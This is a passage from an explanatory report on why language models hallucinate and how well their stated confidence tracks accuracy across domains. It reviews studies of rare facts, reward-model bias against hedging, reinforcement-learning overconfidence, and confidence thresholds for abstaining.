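Newer models show both patterns. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scores the facts in long answers, and GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) separates recall, the share of the known facts that a model produced, from precision, the share of its output that was correct. From the least to the most popular subjects, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.242 to 0.387, while its precision rose only from 0.757 to 0.792. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 0.512 to 0.630. Rarity may therefore make one model produce fewer facts and make a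 larger share of another's claims false, and only the second model needs to hedge more on the claims it makes.

Rarity affects reasoning as well as recall. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) took true-or-false questions about famous people and places and swapped in obscure ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 88% to 67% on questions and from 93% to 71% on claims, where guessing would score about 50%. Some of the rewritten questions also required an extra reasoning step, which may explain part of the drop.

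### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a theoretical minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Someone who has never read a person's birthday can only guess among 365 dates.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate text in which writers usually give a date rather than admit they don't know it. A model that imitates this text well also gives dates for people whose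 birthdays it never saw, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$, the *singleton rate*, the share of them whose question is answered exactly once. (Eight mentions of Einstein's birthday and one each for two other people give a rate of 2 in 10, even though two of the three people are singletons.) Let $|E|$ be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies

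$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

For birthdays, $|E| = 364$. With a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples and $\delta = 0$, the floor is 18%. With a million examples, it is about 8% because the third term is much larger.

$\delta$ measures miscalibration in a narrower sense than the calibration of stated confidence. It is the difference between two shares of the answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability, their total share of the model's output and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ were large, simply rescaling those probabilities would reduce the pretraining error, so a well-trained model should have a small $\delta$.

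The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has a single wording, and that questions come up as often in use as in training. The researchers expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. The assumption that the facts have no pattern matters more for rating domains. A singleton rate is informative about court filing dates or tax thresholds because nobody can work them out from first principles. It doesn't help with sums, because a model can solve a sum it has never seen.

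The floor also doesn't apply to every finished product. Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors. A model subject to the floor can still state its confidence accurately. If it guesses a birthday, for example, it could give its guess a probability of 1 in 365.

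### Graded examples and automatic checks

Developers can easily count the graded examples in each domain because their training records already contain them. Outsiders can do so only if the training recipe is published. The count is misleading when skill transfers between domains, as Yin and colleagues found from chat to mathematics, and when developers filter out easy questions. For one reinforcement-learning dataset, Ettinger and colleagues removed every mathematics prompt that the pretrained model solved in all eight attempts, which left 13,300. A domain can therefore have few graded examples because the model was already good at it. A better measure is the number of prompts on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, since it learns nothing from a prompt when all its attempts get the same score.

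An outsider can more easily establish whether an automatic check exists, usually from the question alone. If one does, exact feedback was possible, but the developer may not have provided it. Whether a check exists also depends more on the individual question than on the subject. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) could score predicted prison sentences with fixed rules, but needed lawyers' criteria and a language model for tasks that rules couldn't grade.

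Automatic checks also make mistakes. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) verified every mathematics question in *RewardBench 2* by hand because programs that extract the final answer are brittle. A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. Huang and colleagues rewrote most of their legal questions to ask for an analysis before the answer, since the analysis often reveals errors that the answer does not.

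But if a reliable check exists, the developer can run it on a few hundred new answers and measure accuracy directly. So the strongest sign of good supervision is found mainly in domains where a rating is least needed.

### Raters and the models that imitate them

When people supply the feedback, their level of agreement indicates how noisy it is. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. The paper treats that figure as a practical ceiling for a model trained on such labels, but a model that learned to predict the majority's choice could in principle do better than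 one expert predicting another.

Measuring agreement multiplies the grading work, because several people have to grade the same answer. High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right, since they may all prefer confident replies. Low agreement could mean that the raters are careless, the question is hard, or there is no correct answer to agree on, and each would need a different remedy.

Developers rarely have enough raters to grade everything, so many rely on a reward model. In the usual design it gives each reply a score $r$, and the scores predict people's choices:

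$$P(\text{raters prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A reward model's training depends only on the difference between the scores it gives two answers, so the model can learn to rank two wrong answers correctly without learning that both are wrong.

A reward model's accuracy varies widely by domain. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% on spotting replies that stray from the question, 96.7% on safety, 84.6% on factual accuracy, 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions. The same model scored 70.85% on Huang and colleagues' test of Chinese legal tasks, which had only two replies to choose from, so guessing scores 50%. It scored below 70% on everyday personal situations in *User-centric Subjective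 Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), where seven reward models with very different RewardBench 2 scores all scored between 60.0% and 68.7%.

Scores for choosing among four replies aren't directly comparable with scores for choosing between two. To pick the best of four, a reward model has to rank it above each of the other three, so 77.6% in mathematics implies at least 77.6% on pairs, and about 92% if the three comparisons were independent. The gap between mathematics and law is therefore wider than the difference between the raw scores.

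A reward model's accuracy should count towards a domain's rating only if that model supplied the feedback. The low score on precise instructions may therefore not belong in that domain's rating. A program can check whether a reply avoids the letter "u", so a developer has no reason to use a reward model there.

The reward model's design can also account for part of a low score. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of creative texts matched for correctness and length, so that they differed only in writing quality. Conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, which is close to guessing, but one that wrote out its reasoning first reached 81.8% in English. On Huang and colleagues' legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 acting as the judge scored 86.85%, and 91.81% when it also saw a reference answer. A developer should therefore test the judge it used in training, though an outsider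 can only test public judges and guess how the developer's judge would perform.

Some preferences differ so much between people that better judges may not help without more information. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where the right reply depends on who is asking, even the strongest model scored below 76% in every domain.

Such a test set takes a lot of work to build, and it tends to overstate the reward model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality where a human annotator confirmed the automatic verdict, which removed most of the doubtful cases that make legal feedback noisy. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good training either. Malik and colleagues found that results can degrade significantly when the reward model comes from a different family than the model being trained.

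### Distance from the training examples

A developer can also measure how much a new question differs from those that received feedback. The usual method turns each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and finds the nearest training examples. This takes little compute once the examples have embeddings. Because it assesses each question separately, it can flag an unusual one even in a well-supervised domain. Kalai and colleagues list such unfamiliar questions among the common causes of error.

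A question can be close in meaning to a training example and still be hard for reasons that distance doesn't measure. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" concern the same fact in similar words. For facts they had stored, nearly all the models that Calderon and colleagues tested did worse when the question reversed the order of the two names in the source text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original order and 74% in reverse. Changing only the phrasing had no significant effect. Distance can also overstate the risk of error, because a model may have learned a method that works far from any example. And the developer can't interpret a distance of 0.4 without first checking how accuracy changes with distance in domains where it can grade answers.

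### Rating a model from outside

Someone without the training data can use substitutes for several of these indicators. Kandpal and colleagues found that document counts in five separate text collections ranked questions in much the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. So an open corpus is a fair substitute for a closed one, at least for general web text. Popularity is easier to measure but less reliable where it matters most. When two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned just one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

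Feedback is harder to reconstruct. An open recipe such as Olmo 3's shows what one developer did, but others may have paid lawyers to grade thousands of answers without disclosing it, so an outsider should treat the number of graded examples as unknown rather than zero. In domains with reference answers, testing the model directly may cost less than reconstructing its training. Calderon and colleagues estimate that running their full set of questions on a leading model costs about $500.

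### Three domains rated

The table rates how well a typical general-purpose model was taught in three domains. The entries are judgements, and those for tax law draw on studies of other legal work. The reward-model figures are for the Skywork model described above.

| Indicator | Competition mathematics | A small country's tax law | Advice on a family conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Plentiful | Scarce, with many facts that appear once | Plentiful but contradictory |
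| Graded examples | Thousands | Unknown, probably few | Some, within general chat |
| Automatic check | Yes, for final answers | For some calculations | No |
| Agreement among raters | Seldom needed | Moderate (0.503 for law and regulation) | Low (0.371 for daily life) |
| Reward-model accuracy | 77.6% (four replies) | 70.85% (two replies, Chinese law) | Below 70% (two replies) |
| Distance from training examples | Short | Long | Short in theme, long in particulars |
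| **Supervision strength** | **Strong** | **Weak** | **Weak** |

Averaging the rows would be a mistake, because a million ratings from people who reward confident replies don't make up for the lack of a check, and a precise check makes disagreement among raters irrelevant. In principle, a developer could use tested domains to estimate a weight for each row, but with only twenty such domains, the six weights would mostly reflect chance. The evidence can therefore support little more than a coarse rating.

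A model may be inaccurate in mathematics despite the strong rating, but a developer can measure its accuracy with the same check that provided the feedback.

The rating is most useful for tax law. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that models can do well on bar exams yet often invent answers about local statutes and the procedures of lower courts. Good results on law in general are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on tax law, and until a tax lawyer has graded a sample, the developer should estimate that accuracy from results in other weakly supervised domains. Splitting tax law further would help. Value-added tax works in much the same way in many countries and is described in a great deal of text, while one country's registration threshold may appear on a single government page.

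Family advice has the same overall rating for a different reason. A tax lawyer could settle most of the tax questions, but no expert can settle whether someone should forgive a brother, so there is no measure of accuracy to use for that part. The same conversation may still include questions with right answers, such as whether a sibling can contest a will. The developer should rate those questions under inheritance law.

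## How stated confidence behaves where teaching was thin

A rating of how well a domain was taught helps predict how often a model will be wrong there. If the model's confidence fell as much as its accuracy in poorly taught domains, no adjustment would be needed. Studies that measure both mostly find that confidence falls much less, and in some models it rises. None of these studies had data on how much feedback a model received in each domain. As a rough substitute, they compare popular subjects with obscure ones, or one benchmark with another.

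### Tracing a common claim

Badhe and colleagues write in their survey of long-tail knowledge that errors become more common as facts become less popular, yet "model confidence does not degrade proportionally". They cite *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments count wrong answers but don't measure confidence.

Zhang and colleagues studied pairs of facts that share most of their wording but have different answers. When they asked a Qwen chat model for a famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial text in which one fact appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as its competitor. Let $P$ be that ratio. Let $R$ be how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gives it to the question it belongs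 to. They found that

$$R = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore adds the same amount to $R$. They also distinguish this effect from rarity, since a well-documented fact can lose out to one that is better documented still. The paper is good evidence about competition between facts, but the survey's claim about confidence needs support from elsewhere.

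### Obscure questions and familiar answers

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked up to six models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Qwen, who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. The models were least accurate on the basketball players, who were the least well-known subjects. Their confidence in wrong answers, measured as the average probability they gave to the answers' tokens, was 0.78 for both films and songs and 0.74 for basketball. The basketball figure covers only three models, because the others got too few questions right to include.

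Under this pattern, average confidence falls mainly because wrong answers become more common, so it falls slowly. Suppose right answers always get a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.76. If accuracy drops from 80% to 20%, average confidence falls only from 0.91 to 0.80.

These are token probabilities, but other measures gave different results for the same models. When the researchers asked the models whether they could answer correctly, the average confidence on questions they got wrong was 0.50 for films, 0.58 for songs and 0.39 for basketball. The basketball judgements matched the outcome only 58% of the time, so the models were also doubting many right answers, and their low average is weak evidence of suitable caution about obscure players. Output consistency, or how often a model repeats its answer when asked again, was much lower on wrong answers, at about 0.3 in all three domains.

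The wrong answers were often familiar names. When GPT-3.5 got birthplaces wrong, it kept giving the same few cities, so the number of distinct cities was only 13% of the number of wrong answers. The typical city it guessed had Wikipedia links in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct one. For films and songs, GPT-3.5 was more confident in a wrong answer if that answer often appeared on the same Wikipedia pages as the subject of the question. For instance, a film's producer is a plausible wrong answer to a question about its director. A familiar answer can therefore keep confidence high even when the question is obscure.

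In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept multiple-choice questions and their right answers fixed and varied how famous the three wrong options were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Across 22 open models, the probability the models gave their chosen option stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however famous that option was. But accuracy fell from 45% when they chose an obscure option to 3% when they chose a very famous one.

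Much of that collapse comes from the test's design. In most versions, the famous options were deliberately wrong, so choosing one almost guaranteed a wrong answer. Making the wrong options more famous also barely changed the accuracy of some open models. Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% when all three were more famous than the right answer.

Better evidence comes from questions that the models had already answered correctly without seeing any options. When the wrong options were better-known names, five models chose the right answer to only 52% of these questions, despite having some knowledge of it. Newer models were also affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. Abdallah and colleagues recorded only these models' answers, so their results don't show whether the models were also overconfident.

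### Confidence from one subject to another

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three small models on school science (the ARC-Easy benchmark), academic and professional subjects (MMLU) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). Each model chose an answer, then stated the probability that the answer was right. The table gives accuracy, then average stated confidence, for the versions tuned to follow instructions.

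| Model | School science | Academic subjects | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83.4% / 93.8% | 59.7% / 91.5% | 69.2% / 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2% / 90.4% | 68.4% / 91.8% | 75.9% / 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6% / 60.4% | 71.7% / 68.7% | 82.5% / 39.0% |

Mistral's accuracy was 23.7 points lower on academic subjects than on school science, but its confidence was only 2.3 points lower. Llama's confidence was slightly higher on academic subjects, even though its accuracy was lower. Qwen's confidence varied a lot but in the wrong direction, and was lowest on common sense, where Qwen did best. A developer who assumed that every model is overconfident and lowered Qwen's confidence would make its calibration on common sense worse.

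The three benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as subject, and nobody has shown that the models received less feedback on one than on another. The results therefore show that stated confidence can fail to match accuracy, but not that limited feedback is the cause.

The option probabilities followed accuracy better before instruction tuning. In the pretrained Mistral, their calibration error was 8.4% on school science and 1.2% on academic subjects. After tuning, the error on academic subjects was 22.3%. The pretrained model's accuracy fell by 20.5 points between the two benchmarks, and its calibration errors were small enough that its average confidence must have fallen by at least 11 points.

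For current models, the most up-to-date results concern a different behaviour, which is whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. If $c$ answers out of $N$ are right and $i$ are wrong, the score is

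$$100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{N},$$

so declining costs nothing and a model that is wrong as often as right scores zero. A second measure, the *hallucination rate*, takes the questions a model didn't get fully right and gives the share on which it gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or giving a partial one.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a late-2026 version from the same company without the questions that had become too easy, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how often four of the models were right when they gave a full answer:

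| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025 version) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025 version) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026 version) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026 version) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |

GPT-5 was about three times as likely as Claude 4.5 Haiku to guess when it lacked the right answer. But the answers the two models gave were about equally reliable, because Haiku could answer far fewer questions correctly. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable. Among the newer models, Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but a far larger share of Carbon's answers are right because it declines many of the questions it would get wrong.

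The leading model also differed by domain in 2025, with Claude 4.1 Opus ahead in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. However, Jackson and colleagues scale each domain's scores relative to the other models tested. That helps someone choose a model for legal work, but it can't show whether one model holds back more in law than in health. They also filtered the questions for difficulty by testing them on models, so a low score in one domain may only mean that its questions were harder.

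When a model knows less about a subject, it can decline many of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, as GPT-4 did on Sun and colleagues' obscure questions. It can do this even if its confidence in the answers it still gives hardly changes.

### Confidence in other languages

A survey by Badhe and colleagues describes large gaps in accuracy between languages. In one benchmark, models did well on questions about culture in the United States and much worse on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic. The two sets of questions differ in both language and subject, and the survey gives no confidence figures for either. The studies by Jackson and colleagues and by Proskurina and colleagues use only English questions.

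Results about obscure subjects may not carry over to languages with little training text. A model asked in Amharic about a famous person may have stored the fact but misread the question, and misreading a question might affect stated confidence differently from lacking the fact.

Token probabilities can also mislead in a comparison between languages. Tokenizers often split words from less common languages into many pieces. If an answer takes five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9 but the product is 0.59. A researcher who multiplies the probabilities could conclude that the model is less sure in Amharic when the answer merely takes more tokens. Asking the model to state a probability on the same questions in both languages avoids this problem.

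### How feedback raises confidence

In the study by Proskurina and colleagues, the pretrained Llama model stated between 47% and 49% confidence on all three benchmarks, although its accuracy ranged from 64% to 82%. Instruction tuning raised its stated confidence to between 90% and 92% but did not make it follow accuracy. On school science, accuracy stayed at 82.2%, so the higher confidence happened to be closer to it, and calibration error fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. On academic subjects, the new confidence was too high, and calibration error rose from 16.6% to 23.7%.

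Feedback might push confidence upwards partly because raters dislike hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied models from 2023 and the human preferences used to train reward models. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The difference is small, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts for being wrong, since models hedge more often when they are wrong.

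The reward model's preference was much stronger. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by an opening such as "I think it's" but no answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The usual formula for turning reward scores into predicted choices predicts that, with the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings, raters would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. Correctness can't explain this, because there was no answer to judge. A slight tendency in the ratings seems to have become a strong one in the model trained on them, although an opening without an answer is an unusual thing to score.

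Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models hedged more often than they used emphatic wording before training on human preferences, and that the reverse was true afterwards. *One Bias After Another* found that newer reward models still penalise hedges. Even if the penalty is the same in every domain, it does the most damage where the model is often wrong, because more of the hedges it removes there were justified.

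Replacing the raters with an automatic check does not solve the problem. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. During training, they tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems, with eight attempts at each. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by a version of expected calibration error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

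They don't report confidence on wrong answers separately, but we can calculate a minimum from their figures. Confidence can't exceed 1, so in any bin the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. An overconfidence error of 0.362 therefore means at least 36% of the answers were wrong. If average confidence over all answers was 0.98, average confidence on the wrong ones must have been at least 0.94, assuming both figures describe the same answers.

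The reward explains why this happens. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to question $x$. Training on correctness alone maximises

$$J = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi(y \mid x).$$

Any probability left on a wrong response lowers $J$, and nothing in the formula rewards uncertainty. Ma and colleagues prove that putting all the probability on one correct response is optimal, although spreading it over several correct responses would score just as well. A small change to a problem can change its answer while leaving the model's probabilities almost as extreme, so the model gives a wrong answer to the new problem with near certainty.

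This happened in mathematics, where feedback is plentiful and exact. So strong supervision of answers can make a model more overconfident on the problems it still gets wrong, which is another reason not to set its confidence by the amount of feedback it received.

Such training can also affect domains it didn't cover. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared how ordinary chat models and versions trained to reason answer factual questions. The table shows the chat model first and the reasoning model second. Accuracy and calibration error cover only the questions that all the compared models attempted.

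| Models | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1,136 → 103 | 12.5% → 10.0% | 0.598 → 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2,492 → 63 | 17.4% → 17.1% | 0.591 → 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% | 0.496 → 0.317 |

All three reasoning models almost stopped declining to answer questions. The two Qwen models had gained no knowledge, so most of their extra answers were probably wrong. Reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain the change, because Qwen models trained only to imitate worked solutions left almost as few questions unanswered (102 and 76).

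The DeepSeek result is evidence against a general rule that reasoning training harms calibration. R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than V3, although its ECE of 0.317 is still poor. The two models differ in more than their reward, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the improvement.

### When lowering confidence helps

In domain B of the earlier example, a model states 90% on average and is right on 62 answers out of 100. Two models could fit that description and need different remedies. Suppose that each states 99% on 70 answers and 69% on the other 30:

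| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right when stating 99% | 50 of 70 (71%) | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| Right when stating 69% | 12 of 30 (40%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Brier score as stated | 0.293 | 0.335 |
| Brier score after subtracting 28 points | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| Brier score with 62% on every answer | 0.236 | 0.236 |

Model X's stated confidence is too high throughout the domain, but it is higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Subtracting 28 points gives 71% and 41%, which nearly match its actual accuracy. Model Y's stated confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right. The same subtraction corrects its average, but users would still trust the 71% answers more than the 41% ones, even though they are no more likely to be right. Stating 62% for every answer would be better, but users still couldn't tell which answers to check.

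Ni and colleagues found the same limit in real models. They replaced confidence with measured accuracy using isotonic regression, a standard method that never reverses the order of two answers. Calibration error fell from 0.513 to 0.017, but AUROC stayed at 0.84 because a correction that keeps the order can't better separate right answers from wrong ones.

Improving AUROC required information beyond the model's confidence. A small network was trained to predict whether an answer was right from that confidence and the number of Wikipedia pages that mention both the question's subject and the answer. AUROC rose to 0.88, and the Brier score fell to 0.081, from 0.103 for the same network with confidence alone.

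The extra information helped least for basketball, the most obscure domain. Sorting answers into right and wrong by confidence alone was 82% accurate for films and 69% for basketball. Adding the page counts raised accuracy to 90% for films but only to 70% for basketball. Few pages mention both a little-known player and a birthplace, so the counts barely distinguish a right city from a wrong one. The models were too confident about these players, and their confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right, so lowering it would solve only part of the problem.

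A developer who compares only average confidence with accuracy can miss poor calibration. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on academic subjects averaged 68.7%, close to its accuracy of 71.7%. But its calibration error there was 29.8%, so it must have been far too confident on some answers and far too doubtful about others. Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score would help with the overconfident answers and make the underconfident ones worse. Before choosing a correction, the developer has to measure accuracy at each level of confidence and calculate AUROC on answers from that domain alone.

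## Setting confidence and deciding when to abstain in each domain

Even if a confidence of 62% is perfectly calibrated, we still have to decide whether the model should answer. In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, call this a classic idea and cite papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters and could reject a smudged one, leaving it to a clerk.

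Chow's reject rule assigns a loss of 1 to misreading a character and a loss of $r$ to rejecting it and leaving it to a clerk. If the machine's best guess has probability $q$ of being right, guessing has an expected loss of $1-q$, so the machine should read the character only if $q$ is at least $1-r$. If a misreading is ten times as bad as using the clerk's time, $r$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 90%.

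### Coverage and risk

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a model answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. A *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

Models X and Y from the previous section were each right on 62 of 100 answers in domain B, and each stated 99% confidence on 70 answers and 69% on the other 30. If they abstain below 80% confidence, each answers 70 questions. X gets 20 of them wrong, so its risk falls from 38% to 29%. Y gets 27 wrong, so its risk is 39%, slightly higher than if it had answered everything.

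Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) point out in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that the curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. If X stated 60% and 30% instead of 99% and 69%, its curve would be the same. A developer can therefore get good results from a badly calibrated model by trying different thresholds, but only in a domain with graded answers to try them on. Calculating the threshold from the costs alone requires calibrated confidence.

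### Deriving the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes the threshold explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $q > t$, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. It is Chow's rule with $t = 1-r$, on a scale where abstaining scores zero.

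For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points, though the paper's list of examples mistakenly gives 2. In domain A, where the model is right 88% of the time, an answer scores $0.88 - 0.12 \times 3 = 0.52$ points on average. In domain B, where it is right 62% of the time, the average is $0.62 - 0.38 \times 3 = -0.52$. The table shows the expected score per answer for three targets.

| Target $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Domain A (88%) | Domain B (62%) |
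|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.20 | −2.80 |

So with a target of 75%, the model should answer in A and abstain in B. If it states 90% confidence in both domains and acts on that figure, it also answers in B, where it appears to gain 0.6 points per answer but actually loses 0.52.

These figures treat all answers within a domain alike, but a model that can tell its better answers from its worse ones can score higher by withholding the worse ones. With a target of 50%, answering all 100 questions in B earns 62 − 38 = 24 points. Model X would earn 50 − 20 = 30 points by giving only the 70 answers on which it stated 99%.

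A target for each answer is stricter than a target for average accuracy. Suppose a customer asks for a system that is right at least 75% of the time. With 900 questions from A and 100 from B, a model that answers everything is right 85.4% of the time and meets the requirement, even though each answer in B loses points on average. A developer who also wants at least 75% accuracy for people asking about B has to specify that separately.

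### Putting the target in the test

Most language model tests don't reward abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false claims.

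Kalai and colleagues propose adding a *confidence target* to the instructions for each question. The instructions would state that the model should answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and how many points it will lose for a mistake. Some human exams already work this way, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Earlier tests of language models have also penalised wrong answers, but most left the penalties out of the instructions. The researchers also want confidence targets in mainstream benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because developers optimise for those.

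Stating the confidence target in the prompt matters because an unstated penalty for wrong answers favours whichever model happens to be as cautious as the test's designer. With a stated target, one model can in principle be the best at every target, by answering more questions when the target is low and fewer when it is high. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets, without asking the model for a probability.

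*Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which depends on the problem and the user, but it uses somewhat arbitrary confidence targets instead. In a product, the target can vary with the stakes. A developer might require 95% confidence for drug doses and 60% for film trivia, however much feedback the model received on either subject. The feedback matters for estimating $q$, the probability that the model's answer is correct, which is then compared with the target.

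### When one threshold serves every domain

If confidence is calibrated in every domain and mistakes are equally harmful in each, a single threshold is the right policy. It works poorly when the same stated confidence corresponds to different accuracy in different domains. If a model states 90% confidence on everything, any threshold below 90% accepts every answer in B, and any threshold above 90% rejects every answer in A.

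Kamath and colleagues studied a less extreme case. They trained a small model, BERT, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and an unfamiliar dataset, such as questions about news articles. The probability the model gave its chosen answer was a good guide to correctness on SQuAD but too high on the unfamiliar questions, so a single threshold for both accepted too many wrong answers to the unfamiliar ones. To keep 80% of its answers correct, the model could answer only 48% of the mixture. Perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones would have let it answer 75% at the same accuracy.

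They then trained a *calibrator*, a separate program that predicts whether an answer is right from the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. Trained on graded SQuAD answers alone, it raised coverage at 80% accuracy to 54%. Replacing half of those answers with ones from a third dataset, different from the unfamiliar one in the test, raised it to 56%. So training the calibrator on mistakes from another domain helps in a new one, though much of the gap remains. Using the extra dataset to train BERT itself helped less, giving 52%.

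Kamath and colleagues also explain why a model shouldn't abstain on every unfamiliar question. Models often answer a fair number of these questions correctly, and a detector that flagged them all would discard the correct answers. The same objection applies to a rule that makes a model abstain wherever training feedback was thin.

A shared threshold can also widen the differences between groups. Jones and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading clue works for most cases but fails for some. In one dataset, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so the classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but haven't yet been treated.

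Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are logically related, raising the threshold until the classifier answered only half the questions increased accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. On CelebA, where the task is to judge hair colour from photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

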